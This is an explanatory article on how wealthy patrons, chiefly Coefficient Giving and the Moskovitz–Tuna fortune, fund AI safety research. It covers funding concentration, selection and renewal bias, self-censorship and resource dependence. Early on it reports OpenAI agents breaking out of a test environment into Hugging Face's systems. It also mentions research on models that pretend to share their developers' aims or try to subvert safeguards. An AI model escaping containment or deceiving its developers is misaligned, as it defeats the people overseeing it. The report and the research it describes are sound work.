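# Independent research organisations and the incentives of their wealthy patrons

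## What does it mean for research to depend on a wealthy patron?

Independent research organisations study questions of public interest outside government and industry. Most depend on grants because they have little to sell, and in some fields a large part of the grant money comes from a few very rich people. Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller paid for much American research in medicine and the social sciences early in the twentieth century, and later donors paid for work on nuclear weapons, energy and public health. Research on AI safety, which tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, also developed with money from wealthy donors. Private money frees researchers from the companies and governments they study, but they still need the continued goodwill of a donor, whose beliefs, reputation and investments may influence their work.

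A recent investigation is an example of this arrangement. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit laboratory Redwood Research, who was contracting with METR. They spent six days at OpenAI and stated in their report of 26 August that they took no payment from the company.

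In November 2025 Redwood received a grant of $36,566,000 from Coefficient Giving, according to grant records cited in TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient is a philanthropic funder and adviser that works mainly with the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grant pays for research on keeping AI systems under control even when they try to subvert their safeguards, and on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that safety infrastructure of this kind "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". By September 2026 Coefficient's staff had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years, according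 to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

### From a fortune to a grant

A patron is a rich individual whose fortune pays for a large part of an organisation's work, directly or through an entity they control. Moskovitz and Tuna are patrons in this sense, and Redwood is their grantee. Their money passes through several legal bodies before it reaches Redwood.

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz give part of their Facebook fortune to the Good Ventures Foundation, a private foundation, which is a charity that usually draws on one family's money. US law allows the family a tax deduction and in return requires the foundation to pay out roughly 5 per cent of its assets a year, keep out of elections and do almost no lobbying. The money now belongs to the charity and the couple cannot take it back, but they can still decide where it goes. Good Ventures' *Governance* lists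 a board of three: Tuna as chair, Moskovitz as secretary and treasurer, and Divesh Makan of the investment firm ICONIQ Capital.

The foundation has no staff, as Tuna explained in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is its advisory funder, which means it finds and selects grants and recommends them to the patrons who pay. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* explains that the staff who investigate grants mostly work for a limited liability company, while the staff who research possible causes work for a separate nonprofit, and neither makes grants. Tuna chairs both boards and Moskovitz sits on both, so the couple hold two of the four seats on each.

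A Coefficient grantmaker investigates Redwood and writes a case for the grant. Coefficient has loosened its rules to speed up its giving, so a typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person. Coefficient then recommends the grant to whichever organisation has suitable funds, and that organisation pays Redwood. According to Open Philanthropy, this was most often the Good Ventures Foundation in 2025.

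Custom partly determines how much the patrons decide along this path. Tuna has delegated real judgment to her colleagues. She told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health, and that she came to feel the urgency of AI by watching the evidence and trusting the colleagues closest to it. But staff choose within limits that the couple can change, and the couple still uses its power to refuse. Coefficient says that it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures opts not to pursue.

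Patrons can also give through vehicles other than a private foundation, each with its own rules on spending and disclosure. A patron who gives through a limited company has no payout requirement, may invest as well as donate, and need not publish a list of gifts. An older page on the Good Ventures site describes such a company, a for-profit investment firm that donates its net earnings to the Good Ventures foundation. The same page mentions a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity, in this case the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The donor takes the tax deduction at once and advises on where to send the money. The charity legally owns the money but almost always follows the advice. Public filings then show a gift from the host charity and leave out the donor's name. For lobbying, which private foundations can do very little of, Coefficient has a social welfare organisation,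 the Coefficient Giving Action Fund.

A pooled fund combines money from several funders and distributes it through a single process. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs one called the Alignment Project, which had reached £27 million when the institute announced its first grants in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth. Other backers include the foundation Schmidt Sciences and the companies Anthropic and Microsoft. A mathematician with a grant from the fund has been paid by a government, philanthropists and AI developers, but nobody could work out how much of that grant came from each.

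Regranting adds a step between patron and recipient, because the funder gives money to other people, who then decide which projects receive it. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide to the field's funders, includes the example of BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years as general support, which it could spend on any part of its work. By 1 November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million in total, an average of about $7,000 each. BlueDot has raised $71 million from all its backers, so no outsider can trace one of those small grants to one fortune. Someone who uses a grant to change career may never think of Moskovitz as a patron, and Coefficient's grantmakers may never learn that person's name.

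### Independent of whom, and in what respect

The word "independent" is incomplete without saying whom someone is independent of. Redwood's researcher was financially independent of OpenAI during the investigation, because OpenAI paid nothing, but Redwood is not financially independent of Coefficient. A newspaper that calls the investigation independent usually means only that it was independent of OpenAI.

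A research organisation is financially independent if it can carry on after a given funder leaves. That depends on its savings, the length of its existing grants and, above all, whether another funder would step in. Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, proposes this last point as the proper test of funding concentration in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026). Lewars argues that counting the funders in a field is misleading if none of the others is big enough to become a grantee's majority funder when the main one leaves. By that test, a great many of Coefficient's grantees are dependent. Lewars discloses that the advisory firm he runs would gain from a wider spread of money, but the test holds regardless of that interest.

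Editorial independence concerns who picks the research questions, who reads drafts before publication, and who can cut a paragraph or stop a report. An organisation can have full editorial independence and still be financially fragile. A three-year unrestricted grant may carry no conditions about content, but the researchers still know when it will run out. Conversely, a company might supply a tenth of an institute's income, which the institute could easily do without, and still have a contractual right to review every paper that uses the company's data. In an investigation like the one at OpenAI, editorial independence depends on which records the investigators may see and what they may publish, so working without a fee does not guarantee it.

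Perceived independence depends on what a reasonable outsider would believe after learning who funds the research. It can fail even when the other kinds of independence hold, and for an organisation that evaluates others, that failure alone may be enough to ruin its work. METR told Transformer, for the article *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, that it had declined donations "in order to maintain our actual and perceived impartiality". Transformer, an AI news publication, has its own stake in the subject. The article discusses where the next wave of AI money will go and whether Coefficient will handle much of it, and discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's primary funder. The disclosure lets readers take the connection into account, but Coefficient still funds Transformer.

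If a grantee's independence fails somewhere, the patron's beliefs are the most obvious thing it might take on. Berger told Smith that Coefficient came to AI safety because the problem seemed "a low probability, but a really big outcome", and an organisation that reasons this way will fit in more easily with Coefficient than one that does not. Patrons in the same field can hold quite different views. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor, lists speed limits and off-switches for AI among his priorities. Schmidt Sciences also funds safety research, but Manifund describes its wider AI portfolio as leaning towards beneficial uses and faster progress in capabilities.

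Reputational worries can stop a patron from supporting work the patron believes in, because a gift associates the patron's name with whatever the grantee says next. A patron may also have a financial interest, when the patron or the patron's foundation stands to gain or lose depending on what the research finds. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is the clearest example among the large funders. Its wealth is a stake in the company, worth about $130 billion when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the more the company succeeds, the more that stake will be worth.

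It is hard to tell from outside whether a funder is acting on financial interest, belief or concern for its reputation. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She is alleging a financial motive, but a funder might also refuse because it thought a pause unwise, or because it thought a pause sensible but disliked being seen with street protesters. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less personal stake in the rivalry between AI companies than others do. The refusal alone is consistent with all these accounts. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Selling shares removes a financial interest but leaves beliefs unchanged, while an anonymous gift may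 ease a worry about reputation but make a financial interest harder to spot.

### Who pays for AI safety in late 2026

Manifund's bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026, is the most complete public list of the field's funders. Manifund, a grantmaking platform, is itself on the list. It warns that many of the numbers are best guesses and that some money appears twice, once when a large funder gives it to a smaller one and again when the smaller one passes it on.

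| Funder | Source of the money | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors whom it advises | $60m | $200m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35m | $64m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
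| Eight other listed funders | Various | $52m | $318m |
| Total | | $566m | $1,852m |

Coefficient's funding has grown rapidly, according to its own figures. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it said it was on track to pass $1 billion for the year, having committed $352 million in August alone.

Some entries for 2026 are much less firm than others. Fortune (2026) noted that the OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion to its causes without giving a time frame. According to TNW's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, the foundation planned to spend that money within a year across four areas, including "AI resilience". In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by November it had published no list of them. Longview,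 which mostly designs giving strategies for rich donors and recommends grants to them, said it aimed to direct $200 million in 2026, on a hiring page that it has since taken down.

The funders in the table are also less separate than they look. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 to give away Tallinn's money through panels of part-time recommenders, and for years it was the obvious alternative for anyone who wanted a funder other than Moskovitz. In its main round of 2026 it recommended $63.13 million, of which Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Both also back Lightcone Commons, a new fund with a similar process. People move between funders as well. Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. The advisory board of the Schmidt programme includes the founder of another fund on Manifund's list and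 Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI. Two funders with different names may therefore not give fully independent opinions, though none of this is improper, as the field is small and expertise in it is scarce.

### How large is the largest share?

On Manifund's figures, Coefficient supplied $409 million of the $566 million given in 2025, or 72 per cent. The $409 million combines two lists in Coefficient's public grants database: $324.3 million from its AI fund and $85.0 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Some of the $85.0 million went to work other than AI safety, and excluding all of it from both Coefficient's contribution and the total lowers the share to 67 per cent. The database also omits some grants, which probably makes the estimated share too low. Coefficient reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, more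 than the database shows for the whole AI fund.

For 2026 the same calculation puts Coefficient's share at 54 per cent, or $1,000 million out of $1,852 million. Much of this apparently rapid diversification depends on the two least certain entries in the table. If the OpenAI Foundation gives the $130 million it described in June, and Longview only repeats its 2025 total, the share comes to 63 per cent. Large multi-year grants also make the annual figures harder to compare, because Coefficient counts money when it commits it. A $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, falls entirely in 2026.

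The share depends just as much on which funding is counted in the total. Manifund's total covers organised philanthropy and leaves out the safety teams inside AI companies, most government money and people who give without an intermediary. A broader count lowers the share. In October 2025 Coefficient estimated that philanthropy spends $9 billion to $15 billion on climate, about twenty times what it spent on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies an AI total of $450 million to $750 million for 2024, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be between 22 and 37 per cent, or somewhat more with its policy grants added. Several months earlier, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote that more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures. His piece, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, was prompted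 by Good Ventures' recent exit from several kinds of work. The two estimates differ largely because they count different things as AI safety. For the organisations that a specialist would recognise as the field, the firmest figure is about 70 per cent in 2025, since it rests mostly on grants already made. A fair guess for 2026 is between 54 and 63 per cent.

These are a funder's shares, which can differ from a patron's. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, more than $200 million of it from donors other than Good Ventures. Coefficient does not say how much of those other donors' money went to AI. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient put expected AI grants for 2026 at around $1 billion from Good Ventures alone, plus money from dozens of other donors, so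 the two shares are nearly equal for that year. Moskovitz's contributions to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons add about two percentage points to his share. That is a small addition for the field as a whole, but it matters a good deal to a grantee that went to those funds looking for a second patron.

Coefficient Giving acknowledged this problem in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, published in October 2025 under its former name. It said that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked others to correct its blind spots. For example, it had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for such work in the meantime. It added that some conservative policy groups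 might do useful work but not suit Good Ventures. Because of such gaps, Coefficient thought it could usually point an outside donor to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the next dollar from Good Ventures.

That multiple is Coefficient's own estimate, from an appeal to donors able to give at least $250,000 a year. The underlying admission that Coefficient is the dominant funder is more persuasive, since it has little to gain by drawing attention to its dominance. But Coefficient also uses the appeal to offer new donors its advice. If they accept, there will be more patrons, but the same staff will still judge which research deserves money. Grantees would be somewhat protected if one family changed its mind, but not if those staff made a mistake. Coefficient seems aware of this, since it names Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund as advisers independent of it.

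The article reports that many of Coefficient's leading grantees want less than half of their income to come from any single source. Coefficient sometimes helps by matching other donors' gifts one for one. Even without a formal match, a grantee that limits each source to half its income can accept another dollar from Good Ventures only after raising a dollar elsewhere. According to Muehlhauser, organisations that Coefficient rates highly still have gaps in their budgets partly because they are trying to diversify and money from anyone else is scarcer than money from Coefficient.

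## How can a patron shape research without giving orders?

A patron can change what a field publishes without giving orders or editing drafts, by choosing which researchers to fund and, a few years later, which of them to fund again. Researchers who hope for funding may avoid subjects that could count against them, or make concessions because they cannot afford to lose the money. Social and professional ties can also influence researchers, since patrons and researchers in a small field tend to know each other and hire from the same pool of people.

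### Choosing whom to fund

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe a case from cardiology. In the late 1970s many doctors believed that drugs which suppressed irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard limited treatment to high-risk patients and judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to establish. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead looked at whether the irregular beats stopped, which they could establish in days or weeks.

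Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate such drugs. By the mid-1980s even researchers without industry money were using the quicker measure. In 1989 a large randomised trial that counted deaths found that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. Estimates of how many people the drugs killed range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

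A funder can find researchers whose methods already suit it and give them the means to do more, a process Holman and Bruner call industrial selection. The companies did not need to change anyone's mind. In 1986 Morganroth recommended the same methods as he had in 1978, before the industry work began, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

An invented example shows how large such a selection effect can be. A hundred research groups study a question to which a patron would welcome one particular answer. Half use a method that gives that answer 60 per cent of the time, and half use a method that gives it 30 per cent of the time, so on average 45 per cent of all findings are welcome. The patron then funds 40 groups that use the first method and 10 that use the second. On average, these 50 groups produce 27 welcome findings (24 + 3), or 54 per cent,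 although every group works exactly as it did before.

An outsider who compared the patron's grantees with everyone else would find a bigger gap. Of the 50 groups without a grant, 10 use the 60 per cent method and 40 use the 30 per cent method, so only 36 per cent of their findings are welcome. The patron's money has changed no results here, although the 18-point difference looks like evidence that it has. Following the same people over time is a better check. A researcher the patron merely selected will use the same methods before and after the grant, as Morganroth did. Old papers and public grant lists often allow this comparison, but rejected applications usually stay private, so an outsider rarely knows whom the patron passed over.

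Funding shifts the literature as a whole less than the funded part of it, because groups without grants keep publishing. If each funded group publishes three papers for every one from an unfunded group, findings the patron likes rise from 45 to 49.5 per cent of the total. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that this effect can grow, because funding leads to publications and publications to promotion, so funded scientists come to hold the prestigious posts. A patron can also publicise the findings it likes. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) argues that this works better after the patron has selected which groups to fund, since there are then more such findings to publicise.

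### Holman and Bruner's model

The money might still have swayed the cardiologists without their noticing, so Holman and Bruner used an earlier model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman to simulate researchers whose judgement money could not affect.

Twenty simulated researchers try to find out which of two treatments works better. In the version based on the heart drugs, withholding the drug succeeds 50 per cent of the time and giving it 45 per cent. In each round, every researcher uses the treatment they believe is better on a number of patients and counts the successes. They then update that belief from their own and their colleagues' results using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

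Holman and Bruner made three changes to Zollman's model:

- **Productivity.** Researchers start with different workloads, between 50 and 100 trials a round.
- **Method.** Each researcher has a personal success rate for each treatment, drawn from a bell curve around the true rate. One might count a patient as a success when the heartbeat settles and another only when the patient survives, so they would report different rates for the same drug. A wider curve means more diverse methods.
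- **Turnover.** In each round there is a 2 per cent chance that a researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives. The newcomer copies the method of someone already there, and productive researchers are more likely to be the model. If researcher *k* runs *E*ₖ trials a round, the chance that the newcomer copies *k* is *E*ₖ divided by the total number of trials that all the remaining researchers run.

The company funds any researcher whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a threshold *T*. In the main simulations *T* is 0.03, so a researcher qualifies if the drug appears to succeed more than 48 per cent of the time. Funding adds *F* trials a round to that researcher's work. With *F* at 100, a researcher who would have run 75 trials runs 175. Compared with an unfunded researcher who runs 75, that researcher supplies more than twice as much evidence to colleagues and is more than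 twice as likely to pass on the method.

Diverse methods made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment even when nobody received funding. Company money lowered the chance further, and larger grants lowered it more. When all the researchers used the same method, the company's choice of whom to fund had no effect because there were no differences in method to select for.

Holman and Bruner then added to their model a public agency that supported any researcher who ran more than 75 trials a round. When the agency counted trials the company paid for, it gave extra money to the company's favourites and made the community less accurate. Accuracy improved when the agency excluded those trials. So a second funder with no stake in the answer can strengthen the first funder's influence by rewarding productive researchers.

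A simulation can refute a general claim, though it cannot measure how often this happens in real laboratories. *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, an online discussion of idealised models, uses this model as a counterexample to the idea that industry funding corrupts science by corrupting researchers. The model treats the company only as a funder with a preference and does not include profit, so a patron who acted from sincere conviction would have the same effect.

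The result applies to real research only as far as the simulation's assumptions hold. Simulated researchers who produce more have more influence, and they all take each other's findings at face value, whereas real researchers can discount a method they distrust. Some evidence links money to output. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites work by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, who found that academics with industry funding publish more, though funders may simply prefer academics who already publish a lot. The simulated researchers also keep one method for their whole careers, and the simulation includes no decisive trial comparing the methods, like the one eventually run in cardiology.

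Holman and Bruner also assume that the company's preferred answer is wrong, and this assumption matters more for judging patrons. If the drug were better, the same money would spread methods that favoured the truth. The model therefore explains how a funder's preference can spread through a field, but not whether that preference is mistaken.

### Choosing whom to renew

The company in this model also knows in advance how each researcher's method will turn out. In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) object that no real funder could know this, and suspect that the assumption produces the result. In their own model, the company starts without this knowledge. It pays for research by some of 100 scientists, then becomes more likely to fund those who report what it wants and less likely to fund the rest. It makes half of its choices at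 random so that it keeps trying scientists it knows little about.

Unexpectedly, the company still often prevented the scientists from agreeing on the truth over 400 rounds, and when methods varied widely it could lead them to the opposite conclusion. The random choices were necessary because without them the company committed too early to scientists who had happened to please it at the start. Adding a second funder that chose entirely at random weakened the company's influence. This is a possible remedy, but it needs more testing.

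Renewal has a similar effect on the hundred groups, again with every researcher being honest. Suppose the patron renews only the 27 groups that reported welcome findings. On average, 24 of them use the 60 per cent method and three use the 30 per cent method, so about 57 per cent of their next findings will be welcome ((24 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.3) ÷ 27).

The patron can get nearly the same result without knowing anything about methods. Suppose the patron starts with 25 groups of each type and, in each of two rounds, renews only those with welcome findings. Groups with the 60 per cent method then outnumber the others by two to one after the first round and four to one after the second. That is the same mix as the deliberate choice of 40 and 10, so the share of welcome findings is again 54 per cent. Not knowing the methods delays the effect by two rounds of grants and leaves far fewer groups.

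Winkle lost funding in this way. After finding that the heart drugs could have deadly side effects, Winkle began to test them more rigorously, and the companies cancelled the contracts. A patron can do the same thing without meaning to. Someone convinced that a danger is real may think that a study that finds no sign of it is weak, and that the group that ran it is a poor candidate for more money.

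Researchers respond to the rules for renewing their funding as well as to a patron's opinions. *Incentives and Creativity* compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates failure, with similar scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health, which reviewed them more often and was quicker to drop them. The Howard Hughes scientists moved towards newer lines of research. A patron who wants quick, visible results may therefore steer grantees towards safe projects, even without having a view about what they should find.

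Grant records make renewals easier to study than first grants. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, 2022) used US tax forms to identify nearly a million grants to institutions involved in science and higher education, and found that funding relationships tend to continue once they begin. Because renewal is so common, it is weak evidence of a patron's preferences. A patron's decision to stop funding a group is more informative, especially if groups of similar quality kept their grants after reaching different conclusions.

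### Self-censorship

A patron's known opinions and past decisions are enough to influence research. Researchers notice who loses a grant and guess what the patron would dislike. They then avoid a topic, soften a conclusion or hold back a critical paper until their grant is renewed.

Researchers may guess wrongly about what a patron would dislike. When they hear that Coefficient does not fund PauseAI US, some may infer that it would also dislike a paper in favour of a pause, whatever its actual reasons for the refusal. If they decide not to write the paper because of this, they won't find out whether the patron would have tolerated it.

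Withholding even a few findings can have a large effect. In the example, 23 of the 50 funded groups report unwelcome findings in the first round. If five of them decide not to publish, welcome findings rise from 54 to 60 per cent of those published. Every published paper is still accurate, but readers no longer see all the evidence.

A researcher who drops a topic out of prudence may later come to believe that it was never important. According to Jaquette's *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, the sociologist Richard Emerson called this process "cost reduction", in which people who depend on someone powerful change their own values so that going along becomes less painful. An anonymous survey would then miss the self-censorship, because the researcher would sincerely deny it.

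Unwritten papers leave no public record, which makes this the hardest of the five routes to observe. An outsider can compare what researchers with secure jobs study to what researchers awaiting renewal study, or look for criticism that appears soon after people leave a field. A lack of criticism is weak evidence by itself, since researchers may be afraid or may agree with the patron.

Outsiders can also see influence where little exists. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, notes that an organisation can avoid a demand by creating the illusion that it has already complied. A laboratory might describe its old project in a new funder's vocabulary, changing the titles of its grants much more than its experiments.

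### The threat of withdrawal

How much a researcher will concede to a patron depends partly on what the researcher could lose. In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) developed a general account of this, resource dependence theory. It holds that organisations need outside resources to survive, and that whoever controls those resources gains power over the organisations.

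The theory builds on Emerson's work from 1962. Emerson treated power as a feature of a relationship, so calling someone powerful only makes sense if we say over whom. The more A wants something that B controls, and the harder it is to get elsewhere, the more A depends on B. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. Jaquette gives the example of a professor who needs research money and a foundation that supplies it. The professor is very dependent on the foundation if no other funder will pay, and much less so if several would.

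According to Pfeffer and Salancik, an organisation's dependence on a supplier rises with the importance of the resource, the supplier's freedom to withhold it, and the lack of alternatives. Importance depends on both the size of the resource and how badly the organisation needs it. A grant that covers 5 per cent of a laboratory's budget may still be critical if it pays for the computers that run every experiment. A patron can usually refuse a grant, whereas an electricity company cannot simply refuse to sell power to a customer it dislikes. But a binding three-year grant agreement removes most of the patron's freedom until the agreement expires.

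On this account, an organisation is vulnerable because its resources might be cut off, even if they never are. The patron does not need to make a threat, because both sides know what withdrawal would mean. Nienhüser adds that giving in can bring further demands, because others see that one attempt worked and expect the next to work too. For example, if a grantee cancels a report after a mild complaint, the patron learns that a mild complaint is enough.

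A patron can also depend on the groups it funds. If it wants a particular kind of research and knows of only two groups able to do it, those groups can refuse requests that an easily replaced grantee would find hard to turn down.

Having several patrons can protect an organisation from losing most of its income at once. Consider two organisations whose patrons each have a 10 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. One gets 60 per cent of its income from a single patron, and the other gets 15 per cent from each of four. The expected loss is 6 per cent of income for both. But the first has a 1 in 10 chance of losing the full 60 per cent that year, while the second has a 1 in 10,000 chance if its patrons decide independently.

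| Share of income lost | One patron | Four independent patrons | Four patrons who react alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 65.61% | 90% |
| 15% | 0% | 29.16% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 4.86% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0.36% | 0% |
| 60% | 10% | 0.01% | 10% |

With four independent patrons, the chance of losing the whole 60 per cent falls from one in ten to one in ten thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The chance of losing at least some of it rises from 10 per cent to about 34 per cent, but the organisation can usually survive the loss. Each patron also has less influence, because the organisation can refuse a request and risk losing only 15 per cent.

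If the four patrons always react alike, this protection disappears, and even partial agreement removes most of it. Suppose each patron's 10 per cent chance of leaving includes a 5 per cent chance of a shared event that makes all four leave, with separate reasons making up the rest. The chance of losing all four is then just over 5 per cent, about 500 times as high as if they acted independently. The shared event could be a scandal in the field or a change of mind by an adviser whom all four trust. For a grantee supported by both Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, it could be Moskovitz losing interest, since he helps to fund both.

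Having more patrons also has drawbacks. ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager reviewed decades of research and report in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health?* that varied income sometimes helps a nonprofit's finances, sometimes harms them and sometimes makes no difference. New sources take staff time, and some donors give less when they think an organisation already has enough support. Patrons may also want incompatible things. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, consider such conflicting demands the most distinctive part of Pfeffer and Salancik's book and regret that later researchers neglected it. An organisation with four patrons cannot satisfy all of them completely, which may give it room to follow its own judgement or may leave all four dissatisfied.

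The evidence for the theory comes mostly from companies. Nienhüser finds the theory well confirmed overall but says it does not specify when an organisation will comply and when it will resist. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, point out that the studies of mergers and shared directors in the theory's founding book compared whole industries, so their findings may not hold for single firms. Wry and colleagues checked every study that cited the book in 29 leading journals between 1978 and 2011 and found that most mentioned it only in passing. The theory is useful for identifying which grantees are exposed to pressure, but it does not reliably predict how many will yield.

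An outsider can often judge how much an organisation depends on its patron from accounts and grant databases, which show its largest source of income, its savings and the length of its grants. These records do not show whether fear of losing the money changed a decision. The most useful evidence of that is what the organisation did when its patron objected.

### Shared circles and hiring

Patrons can also affect research by influencing who runs the organisation. Pfeffer and Salancik thought that outside control worked largely through the choice of executives. Those with power over an organisation influence who gets the top jobs, and they tend to prefer people with backgrounds like their own. A patron may do this from a seat on the board, or just by being more enthusiastic about one candidate. The board has good reason to appoint a director who gets on with its patrons.

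Inside an organisation, people who bring in resources tend to gain influence. Jaquette recalls that scientists and engineers had more say than other academics at the University of Arizona, where federal research grants were the biggest source of revenue. In a research institute with one large patron, the staff member who understands that patron best may gain a similar advantage. Colleagues will ask this person which projects are likely to win support, and may adopt the patron's priorities without meeting the patron.

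Social contact has a comparable effect on people who are not seeking a grant. Researchers and grantmakers who attend the same events and read the same papers come to find the same arguments persuasive. Newcomers then learn from established researchers, a process Holman and Bruner simulated by having each new researcher copy an existing one.

Much of this is visible in public records such as staff pages, board lists and shared authorship, which show who has worked with whom. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) uses such records to trace industry ties among authors, and also among the editors and peer reviewers who decide what gets published. However, a tie is only an opportunity for influence. In a specialised field, the best-qualified candidate will often already know the patron, and a rule against hiring anyone with connections might exclude most of the people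 who understand the subject.

### When selection is not bias

A patron's influence may also make research better. Suppose the answer the patron welcomes in the example is correct. The 60 per cent method then gets the question right twice as often as the other method, and a patron who funds 40 groups that use it has picked the more reliable researchers. All the figures stay the same, including the 54 per cent after selection, the 57 per cent after renewal and the 18-point gap between grantees and the rest, so an outsider cannot tell from them whether the patron has good judgement or a bias.

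A funder who cannot pay for everything has to choose, and choosing competent researchers favours some conclusions if competent researchers reach them more often. The usual idea of bias does not fit this situation well. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* quotes the philosopher Torsten Wilholt, who says preference bias occurs when a result unduly reflects the researchers' preference for it. If a patron only chooses whom to fund, the individual results may all be free of that fault, so anyone who accuses the patron of bias has to show that the patron chose on bad grounds.

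A patron may also choose a question because others have neglected it. If most of the patron's grants go to research on whether AI systems deceive their developers, researchers will publish far more about deception, but their studies need not favour either answer. That defence is reasonable, but O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) argue in *Industrial Distraction* that accurate and often high-quality research can still mislead people about what matters. Coca-Cola, for example, paid for extensive research on the link between inactivity and obesity, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount. The link is real, but attention to it suits a company that sells sugary drinks. Filling a gap does less harm than creating one elsewhere, so an outsider judging a patron has to look at the whole field, including what other funders support.

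Even a patron who sincerely chooses researchers on merit can end up with too many who think alike. The public agency in Holman and Bruner's simulation rewarded only productivity, but it still amplified the company's earlier choices. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) warns more generally that competitive funding may make researchers' viewpoints more alike, leaving blind spots that a more varied community would probably correct.

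The best evidence about a patron's motives comes from cases where the patron must choose between competent research and welcome findings. The drug companies dropped Winkle after the research had become more rigorous, which is hard to explain if they wanted quality. Renewing a careful group's funding after it reports something unwelcome suggests that a patron does value quality. Such cases are few, but each is better evidence than a count of the grantees who agree with the patron.

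A test that both sides accept also helps. Cardiologists could eventually count deaths, and AI safety researchers have comparable tests for some narrow questions, such as whether a monitoring system catches a model trying to evade it. They have no test yet for how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, the concern that brought Coefficient into the field. If its staff have favoured the wrong researchers on that question, the mistake could last a long time even though everyone acted in good faith.

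## What have studies found about funders and the work they fund?

The influence of funders' interests on research is best measured in medicine, where trials funded by the company that sells a drug favour the drug more often than other trials do. Researchers have looked for similar patterns in energy, nuclear policy, education and business regulation, usually with poorer data. Depending on the field, they have compared conclusions, tone or choice of topic, or asked analysts what they leave unsaid. These methods can show that funders and recipients agree, but showing that the money caused the agreement is much harder, and few studies have come close.

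### Conclusions

Researchers who study drug funding usually collect the published trials in one area of medicine, sort them by who paid, and count how many favour the product. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that this method suits medicine because most trial reports declare their funding, and trials of similar treatments are often alike enough to combine. Hundreds of these comparisons have appeared since the mid-1990s.

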